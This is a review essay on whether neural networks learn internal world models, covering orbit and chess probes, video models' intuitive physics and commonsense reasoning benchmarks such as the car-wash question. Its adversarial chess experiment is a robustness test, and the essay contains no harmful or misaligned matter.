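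An ellipse is a good model of a single orbit, so a negative result may mean only that the tester looked for the wrong model, as with black and white discs. But the reply does not overturn the original finding. Liu and colleagues used a simpler world, with one planet, a fixed pull from the sun and one time interval. Their evidence for forces comes from probes, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use what it had learned on new tasks. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone using a network to discover an unknown law would not have that hint.

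### Chess against a hostile opponent

Balogh and Jelasity call a network *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal choice proves it unsound. They trained 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, using six collections of games and four training goals. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

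The networks then played Black against a program that tried to make them play illegal moves. Before each turn, the program checked, for every legal move, the probabilities the network would give to illegal replies. It then played the move that made some illegal reply most likely. The attack succeeded if the network made an illegal move at any point in the game.

None of the 24 networks was sound. The attack succeeded in 97.2% of games against a network trained to predict moves in 10 million random games. An opponent that chose legal moves at random succeeded in 67.3%, and one that played the legal move to which the network assigned the highest probability succeeded in 17.2%. An error rate measured on familiar games is therefore a poor guide to how a network will do against an opponent looking for its weak points.

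Networks trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess looked much more robust. The attack succeeded in only about 39% of games against the one trained in the usual way, to predict what comes next. But the rate rose to 66.7% when each game began with 20 random moves, and to 86.4% with 60. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had looked sound because its own moves tend to lead to positions like those in its training data. Many of the 24 networks also became unreliable as soon as a game exceeded 150 moves, the longest they had trained on, although the length of a game should not matter to a network that works from the board alone.

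They also fitted linear probes for the chessboard, and the results differed from those for Othello. An attack designed to make the probe misread the board succeeded in 54.1% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, a lower rate than random moves achieved. When that network made an illegal move under this attack, the move would have been legal on the probe's board only 14.4% of the time. In most of these cases, then, the network's activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the network still made it. Training networks both to predict moves and to represent the board made almost no difference to soundness.

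Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their networks. I think this goes a little too far. Their probes read only the last layer, while the successful edits to the Othello network began in the middle layers, so the probes could have missed a record of the board that earlier layers use.

### Mazes and simple machines

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies and colleagues found that transformers trained to solve mazes have internal features representing which cells are connected. By intervening on these features, they confirmed that the networks use them. However, the input listed the connections, so the networks had to hold and use a map but did not have to infer one.

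Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that engineers had built specifically to predict the effects of actions. They tested three designs, one of them a JEPA of the kind LeCun favours, on simulated tasks such as controlling a pole attached to a moving cart. They call a world model *faithful* if no two states share an internal representation and

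f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

On the right, action a changes state s to f(s, a), and r maps the result to an internal representation. On the left, r maps the original state to its representation, and f̂ predicts how that representation will change, which should give the same result as the right side.

None of the systems modeled its environment faithfully. Two of them could earn high rewards even when their internal predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. Positions were easy to read from the activations, but velocities were harder, particularly when the system learned from images. These results do not contradict the theorem that general agents contain world models, because these agents had only narrow tasks.

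### From small networks to large ones

Most of the networks in these experiments are small and trained on one kind of data, which lets researchers know the true state exactly and change the network as they like. The experiments show that training on prediction alone can produce an accurate, usable record of a hidden state, but that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee one. They cannot show how often a commercial model trained on a large part of the web forms such records, or how often it predicts well without them. Yuan and Søgaard's result makes it less likely that board records are peculiar to one small network, but their language models also had to train on Othello games first.

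Vafa and colleagues tried a reduced version of the force test on three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these proprietary models, so they put the data in the prompt. They listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the size of the force at ten of them without saying what the numbers were, and asked for the numbers at the other positions. Most of the answers were poor.

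The pattern was detectable in the published example, where multiplying either of the first two known forces by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. All three models were trained on text that explains Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. But Vafa and colleagues tested only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Unlike the Othello network, current chatbots can write out the board after every move or run a program that keeps track of it. The state is then in the text or the program, so the activations may not need to hold it for long. A chatbot might play legal chess this way even if its network would fail Balogh and Jelasity's test, so tests of large models need to specify whether the model may use notes and tools.

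## Whether video models learn how physical objects behave

Researchers can write down the exact state of a board game or a simulated orbit, but they have no such record for films of kitchens and streets. To test whether a network keeps track of physical objects, they have therefore borrowed a method from psychologists who study infants.

### Measuring surprise

In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a psychologist shows an infant two matched scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measures how long the infant looks at each. Infants a few months old look longer when a barely supported box does not fall, which suggests that they expected it to fall. An infant might also look longer because one scene is more interesting, so experimenters usually show ordinary scenes first to get the infant used to the display.

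Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, a video version of the JEPA design that LeCun, one of the co-authors, favours. In training, it predicts abstract representations of large blocks hidden from its videos. In the test, it receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. Its surprise at time t is the prediction error

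Sₜ = ‖ p(f(past frames)) − g(next frames) ‖₁

Here f turns the past frames into a list of numbers, p predicts the list for the next frames, g computes the actual list for those frames, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. Real lists are much longer, but suppose each has two numbers. A ball rolls behind a screen, and the network predicts (0.2, 0.9) for the moment when the ball should come out. If the ball appears and the actual list is (0.3, 0.8), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If nothing appears and the actual list is (0.2, 0.1), the surprise is 0 + 0.8 = 0.8.

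A complicated scene is hard to predict even when nothing impossible happens. On one benchmark, V-JEPA's average prediction error was only about 1.5% higher for impossible videos than for the matching possible ones, a smaller difference than the usual variation between scenes. The test therefore compares matched pairs. For judging a single video, the highest error at any moment works better than the average, because it depends less on how complicated the rest of the scene is.

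### What V-JEPA expects

The benchmark was IntPhys, which *IntPhys 2019* introduced as a set of closely matched videos of possible and impossible events. In the impossible videos, objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. The largest V-JEPA network assigned a higher surprise score to the impossible video in 98% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and two chatbots that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than networks with random parameters.

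V-JEPA needed little variety in its training data. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorial videos, repeated until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, still chose correctly in over 70% of pairs for every property tested. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence against the need for *core knowledge*, the innate systems for representing objects that some psychologists attribute to infants. The result shows that a general learning method can acquire expectations about how objects behave from video, though infants may acquire them in another way.

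The results varied by physical property. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA model did no better than untrained networks at detecting that one object had passed through another, that an object had stayed still after being struck, or that an object had changed colour. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each property, although they report that using one fixed number made little difference.

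Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod raise a more basic objection in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*. Violations such as an object "teleporting" also differ from natural video at a low level, so a network that had learned only that patches of colour move smoothly would predict them poorly, even with no notion of an object. The objection is weaker when the impossible event happens behind a screen, because no frame shows a sudden jump. V-JEPA did worse on those videos, but so did people, and it matched or beat people's accuracy on every IntPhys property.

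### Longer gaps and moving cameras

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), partly the work of the same researchers at Meta, contains 1,416 videos in realistic computer-generated settings, many with a moving camera. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick is in the way, the ball should bounce off it, and it is impossible for the ball to pass straight through. When there is no brick, the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of direction is impossible. The ball's path alone therefore does not reveal which videos are impossible.

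| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Abstract representation | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Abstract representation | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed pictures | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

Even with the best of several settings, the models score close to the 50% expected from guessing. Camera movement was not the main cause, because the models did about as badly when the camera stayed still. Bordes and colleagues suggest limited memory as an explanation. Objects stay hidden for longer in these videos, and the predictive networks process only 16 to 32 frames at a time. If the ball has dropped out of that window before it should reappear, the network has no basis for predicting its return, so the ball's absence does not raise the prediction error.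 A low score may then reflect the short window rather than a failure to learn that objects persist.

Results on the older benchmark also weaken the case for abstract prediction. Cosmos nearly matched V-JEPA 2 there, although Bordes and colleagues count it as a pixel predictor because it predicts a compressed version of each frame from which it can reconstruct the picture. The earlier finding that pixel prediction performs close to chance was based on a single model, VideoMAEv2.

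### What the activations contain

A network might hold information about an impossible event that does not show up in its surprise. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) looked for such information by fitting probes to networks trained to predict representations (V-JEPA), to fill in missing pixels (VideoMAE) and to generate video by removing noise (LTX-Video). On IntPhys 2, a probe had to rank both possible videos in a group above both impossible ones, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The strongest kind of probe, a small network that reads the whole sequence of activations, succeeded in 73.9% of groups for VideoMAE, 64.7% for V-JEPA and 48.4% for LTX-Video.

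On a second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, V-JEPA scored highest, with 95.0% of pairs correct, followed by VideoMAE with 91.9%. No training method ranked first on both benchmarks. The IntPhys 2 ranking is uncertain because the test contained only 51 groups and results varied between runs.

Nearly all the pairs in the second benchmark came from GRASP and InfLevel-lab, where choosing by V-JEPA's surprise had given the right video only about two-thirds of the time. The model's activations evidently contain information that its surprise doesn't reflect. But the probe had trained on almost 3,000 labelled pairs from the same sources, so it may also have learned what impossible events look like in those videos. Linear probes solved at most about half the pairs.

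Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, traced where physical information arises in V-JEPA 2. Linear probes trained to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos performed near chance in the early layers, then reached 85% to 95% accuracy about a third of the way through the network. A moving ball's direction became readable at the same depth, and its speed earlier. The directions in activation space that encode the ball's motion are almost entirely separate from those that mark an event as impossible, whereas a video game's physics engine would use one record of the ball's direction for every calculation.

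The network uses some of this machinery. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed the local processing of certain components at that depth, the network did much worse on physics and on the order of events but classified photographs almost as well as before. They conclude that the network's physical information is spread over many activations and tied to particular tasks. That is enough for some predictions, but it is not the record of entities and properties that Marcus wants to find.

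### Two pictures with opposite futures

A video generator has to produce a future rather than judge one, and several benchmarks score its videos individually. VideoPhy rates their physical common sense, WorldModelBench scores how well they follow instructions and physics, and Physics-IQ compares them with recordings of what actually happened. Joseph and colleagues cite a finding from Physics-IQ that a video's visual realism is only weakly related to its physical accuracy.

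Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Flip Test* that such scores can miss physical errors in videos that look plausible. Given one picture of a box that will stay on a desk and another of a box that will fall, a model could generate a convincing video of the box staying put in both cases, even though the second box should fall. Their benchmark, FlipTest, therefore uses pairs of nearly identical pictures, one on each side of a physical tipping point.

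Let m be the distance from the tipping point, such as how far a box's centre of mass lies beyond the edge of a desk. The box falls if m is greater than 0 and stays if m is less than 0. In one pair, the centre of mass of a 20-centimetre cube is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture and 2.9 centimetres beyond it in the other. Other tasks involve seesaws, dominoes, and balls that are slightly too wide or slightly too narrow for a pipe. The 1,680 pictures form three tests:

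| Test | Pictures | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 600 | Whether the prediction changes when the outcome does |
| Controls | 600 | Whether it also changes when the outcome does not |
| Sweeps | 480 | Where along the range it changes |

Of the 300 pairs, 150 come from a physics simulator, which confirmed every outcome. The other 150 look like photographs, and Luo and colleagues call them real scenes, but only 59 of the 300 pictures in these pairs are frames from films of events the team staged. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills, in which the team determined the right answer by changing one thing in the picture.

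Each of 11 video models received a picture and a prompt that named both possible outcomes, and generated one video. Two vision-language models, which take pictures or video as input and answer in text, then labeled the outcome shown in the video without being given the right answer. A pair counted as solved only if both vision-language models labeled both videos as showing the right outcome.

The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. The worst averaged 5.7%. Cosmos3-Super, the flagship of a family Nvidia built for physical tasks, averaged 13.7%, about the same as a general-purpose open model, so the low scores are not limited to small or old models.

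### How a model can score below chance

Someone who tossed a coin for each picture would get both right with probability ½ × ½, or 25%. A model that always draws a falling box gets exactly one picture right in every pair. Half its videos are correct, but it solves no pairs at all. A score below 25% is therefore a sign that a model's two answers are usually the same, and the results for all 11 models together confirm it:

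| Result | Simulated pairs | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 857 | 912 |
| Different outcomes, but wrong | 42 | 55 |
| Unclear video, or judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |

The scoring rule also lowered the scores relative to a coin toss, which never gives an unclear result. But this was not the main reason they were low, since Gemini Omni Flash solved only 8 (7%) of the 112 simulated pairs on which it received a clear verdict. The judging was imperfect too. One judge matched people's labels on 79% of a sample of 600 videos, but errors of that size could not give such a low score to a model that usually got the outcome right.

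The table also shows a difference between real and simulated scenes. When a model drew clearly different outcomes for a real pair, they were the right way round about 85% of the time. For simulated pairs the figure was 59%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few cases. The models evidently respond to something relevant in the real scenes, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it is familiar visual cues, such as a ring that is obviously wider than the post it has to fit over. Some of the real tasks require little sense of distance or balance, such as those that depend on whether a brush has paint on it.

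### Controls and sweeps

A model that changed its prediction with every small shift in the object's position would solve some pairs without tracking the tipping point. The controls test for this by placing the object at four equally spaced positions, −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ, so that only the middle step crosses the tipping point. The score is the share of middle steps that change the prediction, minus the share of outer steps that do. All 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and no score was reliably different from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer on 61% of middle steps and 15% of outer ones, a score of +0.46.

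In the sweeps, the object moves through 30 positions, most of them close to the tipping point. The three video models tested generated videos showing the event about equally often on both sides of that point, and they tended to show the same outcome for a given task wherever the object stood. Two vision-language models changed their answers near the tipping point, though somewhat too early.

### Where the right answer gets lost

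To show correctly what happens next, a model has to read the positions in the picture, predict the outcome and draw it. Luo and colleagues tested the drawing separately by stating the correct outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash then solved 73.7% of pairs, up from 18.3%. Only one judge scored these videos, but using one judge had raised the model's original score on real pairs by just 3.4 percentage points. The model can usually draw the right event when told what it is, but it still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs, so some errors come from the drawing itself.

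The team then gave the pictures to another vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon. It solved 87.3% of the real pairs by answering directly. When it could write and run a program to measure the picture, it solved 93.3% and made three errors on the 480 sweep pictures. Adding a physics simulator changed 4 of 761 answers, so the physics in these tasks is easy once the distances are known.

This shows that the picture contains the deciding information, but it does not rule out that a network trained to predict video could learn to use it. Gemini 4 Argon also trained on text, which presumably includes many explanations of why things topple, and the measuring program applied rules of that kind. Gemini 4 Argon differs from the video models in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. Its success also does not mean that vision-language models are good at physics in general. The ones tested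 on IntPhys 2, which are older, were close to chance at following hidden objects through a video, which measuring a single picture does not require.

### Objective, data, drawing or action

LeCun's explanation is that predicting pixels is the wrong objective. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys supports this, but Cosmos also did well on that test. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE gave the best probe result and V-JEPA scored near chance. FlipTest did not include a JEPA because JEPAs produce no video for the judges to watch. So far, the evidence does not show that predicting abstract representations is either necessary or sufficient for learning how objects behave.

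The need to generate every pixel explains less of the video models' failures than one might expect, because the models improved so much when given the outcome. It cannot explain V-JEPA's failures, because V-JEPA does not generate pixels.

The training data and objective together better explain the FlipTest results. Ordinary footage seldom shows the same box first just inside the edge of a desk and then just beyond it. A model that learns the usual outcome for each kind of scene will make few errors on such footage, so training does little to teach it to measure the overhang. This fits the sweeps, where the models' answers depended on the task and not on the position. Garrido and colleagues similarly suggest that V-JEPA missed collisions because collisions are rare in its training videos. The kind of footage also matters, since V-JEPA stayed near chance when trained only on short clips of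 hand movements such as throwing or uncovering something.

If this explanation is right, more video of the same kind will improve the models only slowly. Luo and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tried, training on minimal pairs. This would make the usual outcome a poor guess, much as repainted photographs made texture a poor guide for image classifiers.

Garrido and colleagues also say that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. None of these experiments tests that directly. Gemini 4 Argon's results show that a system can answer FlipTest's questions without having handled objects, although it may have relied on text by people who had. Two of the 11 video models were built for robotics and averaged 8.0% and 6.3%, but predicting video for robots differs from learning from one's own actions.

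### Robots

A network can control a robot usefully despite failing these tests. The Decoder reports that V-JEPA 2, which scored 57.5% on IntPhys 2, controlled two robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories without further training. It succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at tasks such as grasping a cup or moving an object. It plans from a photograph of the goal by predicting the results of various movements, as in LeCun's design, and plans again after each move. New camera images therefore correct many of its errors before they build up. The tasks also don't require it to remember an object that has been out of sight for several seconds.

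Feedback helps a robot less when its first mistake cannot be undone, as when it puts a glass down with too much of the base over the edge of a table. FlipTest is more directly relevant to such cases, and to plans to let robots practise inside video models. If the simulated glass stays put wherever the robot leaves it, the robot cannot learn from the simulation where it is safe to put one.

Luo and colleagues did not connect any of the models to a robot. A controller can also use a network's activations, which may contain information that its videos do not show. The measuring program would be an accurate substitute, but it typically took about ten minutes per picture.

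## What common sense learned systems acquire

AI researchers use "common sense" to mean the everyday knowledge that nearly every adult has and uses without effort, such as knowing that a box will fall when most of it hangs over the edge of a desk. It also covers purposes, places, money and time. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge language models have acquired and whether the models use what they have.

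### Knowledge that nobody states

The computer scientist John McCarthy made common sense a goal for AI in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He proposed that a program has common sense if it works out for itself the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. His example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program has the facts that his car is at home and that people can walk around a home and drive around a county. It should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive. People rarely state such facts, so somebody had to write them down for the program.

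In 1984, Douglas Lenat began a large-scale effort to write down common sense by hand as statements in formal logic, in a database called Cyc. Cyc can deduce that trees die from the statements that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die. The database grew to tens of millions of entries, but such a list has no natural end, because people seldom notice this kind of knowledge until something goes wrong without it.

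Language models learn from text, but people mostly write to tell readers things they don't already know. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found that "murdered" appears in text far more often than "exhaled", although people exhale far more often than they are murdered. A model that assumed events happen as often as they are written about would be badly wrong about people, and it might never read the most obvious facts.

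The gap is smaller than this suggests, because writers rely on obvious facts even when they don't state them. Few people write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but many describe driving there, waiting in the queue and driving home in a clean car. Almost nobody describes walking there and coming home to a clean car. Representing the requirement can help a system predict such stories. Children's books and safety warnings also state many things that adults take for granted.

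### The Winograd challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing for this knowledge with Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar allows either reading in each sentence, so a reader needs the unstated fact that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside. A program that always picked the noun people mention more often would get one sentence right and the other wrong.

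According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original Winograd schemas scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 90.1%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues review this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque set out the challenge. Kocijan and colleagues accept that systems have beaten the challenge, but describe the schemas only as seeming to require commonsense knowledge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* says more directly that a system could exploit weaknesses in the test without human-level intelligence.

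One weakness is that some of the questions can be answered by word association. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and removing trees, so a program could answer both versions without understanding what happened. In 2018, Paul Trichelair and others classified about 13% of the questions as answerable this way. That is too few to account for a score of 90%, but the models may also have learned subtler cues from fine-tuning on similar problems. Some researchers suggested asking for explanations as well as answers, which would have made the questions harder to write and mark.

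### Filtering out statistical cues

WinoGrande, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published in 2019, tried to remove such cues automatically. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems like Levesque's, and a program then filtered them:

1. RoBERTa turns each problem into a list of numbers.
2. Many linear classifiers, each trained on a random part of the collection, try to pick the answers from these numbers.
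3. The program discards problems that the classifiers usually get right without having trained on them, and repeats the process.

The filter removes problems that a linear classifier can solve using the numbers RoBERTa, a trained network, produces for each sentence, on the assumption that the wording of such problems probably gives away the answer. But the classifier might also succeed because RoBERTa's numbers already encoded the sentence's meaning, and the filter removes those problems too. On the remaining problems, RoBERTa scored at most 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people.

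HellaSwag, published the same year by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers replaced any that a classifier could easily spot. People chose correctly more than 95% of the time and the best models less than 48%.

These gaps did not last, and by 2026 language models had come close to human performance on most established commonsense benchmarks, as Tang (2026) notes in *BrainBench*. Filtering removes only the cues that one generation of models can find, so a later model that does well may have learned the missing facts or found cues that the filter missed, and its score doesn't show which.

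### BrainBench

Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, has 100 questions for which the usual answer is wrong. They fall into 20 categories, each built around a particular trap. One question is whether a person with a dead car battery should drive to the parts shop. Tang reports putting each question to eight models ten times, but the results tables show 300 responses per model, which is three per question.

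Anthropic's four Claude models did best, with 74.3% to 80.3% of responses correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with extended thinking (extra text that the model generates before answering), and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%. Questions with an implicit physical constraint were among the hardest, averaging 40% correct. The two GPT-4o models got none of these right, so the other six averaged about 53%.

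In one such question, a customer has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The question gives the distance but leaves out what decides the answer:

- Returning a car means that the car ends up at the agency.
- The car is not there yet.
- Walking moves only the customer, while driving moves the car too.

McCarthy's program could have deduced the answer from these facts. A system that bases its answer on the distance will output "walk", which is right for most errands across the street.

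The scores for single categories are rough because each category has only five questions. Extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on physical constraints by 6.7 points, which is one response out of 15. Tang also collected no human answers, and some questions are less clear-cut than intended. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away. The approved answer is to sail, but the owner might sensibly walk over and ask for a mechanic. Three of the 100 questions were never answered correctly by any model. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but without human answers it is hard to rule out faulty questions.

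### Newer models

Scores have risen quickly on a similar test, SimpleBench, which has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social cues, including some trick questions (Epoch AI, *SimpleBench*). SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people averaged 83.7% and the best of the first 13 models scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score in November 2025, 76.4%, and Doroshenko's newsletter put Claude Fable 5 at 81.9% in June 2026.

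Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, from a copy of the leaderboard dated 8 September. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, marks these figures as unverified. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so a three-point lead over it could easily be due to chance.

Other researchers still find questions that recent models get wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that encourage calculation. A model passed if it identified the problem and did not supply a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, passed 54.8% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. But Wu and colleagues rewrote requests when a strong model had spotted the problem, and kept those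 that produced failures. The results therefore show that such requests are easy to construct, but they do not show how often a user would encounter one.

### Missing, unused or misled

A wrong answer to a trick question could mean that the system lacks a fact, that it has the fact but doesn't apply it, or that the wording would mislead almost anyone. Testing for the same fact in three ways would help separate these explanations. If the trick question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the tester could first ask whether a car wash can clean a car that is parked somewhere else. In a new conversation, the tester could ask for a plan for the morning that includes washing the car, without mentioning walking or the distance. The tester would then ask the trick question itself.

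| Explanation | Bare fact | Ordinary request | Trick question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The fact goes unused | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The wording misleads | Right | Right | Wrong |

Like FlipTest's pictures, each question also needs to be paired with a similar one that has the opposite answer, such as one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment, but none of the studies below includes all of it.

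Wu and colleagues went back to failures by four models and asked the models about the obstacle without the surrounding task. Over 90% of the answers were right. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but that the task suppressed it. However, they tried this only on responses that had mentioned the obstacle and then complied anyway, so there was little doubt that the models knew about it. Responses that never mentioned the obstacle, which made up between 29% and 60% of the total depending on the model, would be more informative, because some of them might come from missing facts.

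Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used twins. In one of their 100 pairs, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the need for a vehicle. If p_A is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply, its *selectivity* is

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0.

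| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models tested showed some selectivity, so their answers depend on the requirement and not only on a habit of caution. The human figures are somewhat flattering because the same ratings were used to select the questions. The models were weakest when an object had to be present somewhere, as at the car wash. They chose correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

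*The Model Says Walk* also measured how the preference for walking changes with distance in seven models whose parameters are public. Let s(d) be the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus that of "drive" when the destination is d metres away. If the need for the car settled the matter, s would be negative at every distance. Instead, the researchers found roughly

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee shop(d) + δ

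where δ is a negative number that is different for each model. A trip to the car wash and a trip for coffee gave curves of the same shape, one lower than the other. Six of the seven models therefore recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The requirement acts as one consideration to weigh against the distance, when it should overrule it. Part of the shift may not come from the requirement at all, since a question that mentions a car could make the word "drive" more likely.

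### Prompts and activations

If a model fails to use a fact it has already learned, a prompt that draws attention to the goal should help, even if it adds no facts. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of several conditions. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving. Adding details such as where the car was parked raised the rate to 30%, while instructions to describe the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. The effect is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions, used alone, produced the right answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 100 trials, but in at most 30% of trials when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use.

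Neither study checked whether the instructions simply made the model more likely to answer "drive". *The Model Says Walk* checked this for three similar prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04.

The same group examined the internal activations of two models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). Linear probes detected whether the requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then ran each model on a version of the question that stated the requirement and copied some of the resulting activations into its run on the original question. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

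*The Model Says Walk* concludes that the models represent the requirement but fail to use it in the decision, which is more than its evidence supports. The questions came from an earlier benchmark, and only four of the 100 pairs the paper audited from it differed by a minimal edit, so the probes might have picked up differences in wording. The copied activations also came from a prompt that stated the requirement, so the change in Qwen3-14B shows that the model can use the information when it is supplied, not that the information was present in the original run. A more direct test would be to strengthen whatever the probe finds in the original run, without adding anything from another prompt.

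### People and trick questions

People also fail to apply facts they know. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people said "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The other 28.5% presumably knew that a car wash needs a car. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have assumed that the car was already there, since it is odd to ask whether to walk if walking would defeat the purpose.

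Of the 53 models in the same test, only five answered "drive" in all ten runs, and 33 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes answered "drive" but gave the wrong reason, claiming that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive.

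Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, compare such errors to weak inhibitory control in people, a reduced ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another. They cite work that attributes the errors to training models to predict the next word, which favours the usual continuation. This explanation fits the car-wash answers, but the resemblance to human error may be superficial. Wunderlich's respondents chose between two buttons with little time to think, while many of the models wrote out their reasons and still chose to walk. Giving people and models the same questions, with the same opportunity to reconsider, would show whether the same wording misleads both.

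## Whether language models represent other people's beliefs and intentions

Many of the facts that speakers leave unstated are about other people. When a guest asks whether there is any coffee left, the host has to infer that the guest wants some. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. A belief is a hidden state, like the position on an Othello board, and it can be out of date. A system that predicts what people will write or do next could therefore benefit from tracking what each person believes as well as what is true.

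### The false-belief task

In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look for the marble in the basket, because she did not see Anne move it. A system that tracks only the marble would answer "the box". If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, "the box" would be right, and a system that always named the first hiding place would be wrong.

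*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes another common version of the false-belief test, in which a character reads a misleading label on a container they have never looked inside. It also notes that a model could pass such tests without theory of mind by always predicting that the character is mistaken. Testers therefore need matching stories in which the character's belief is true.

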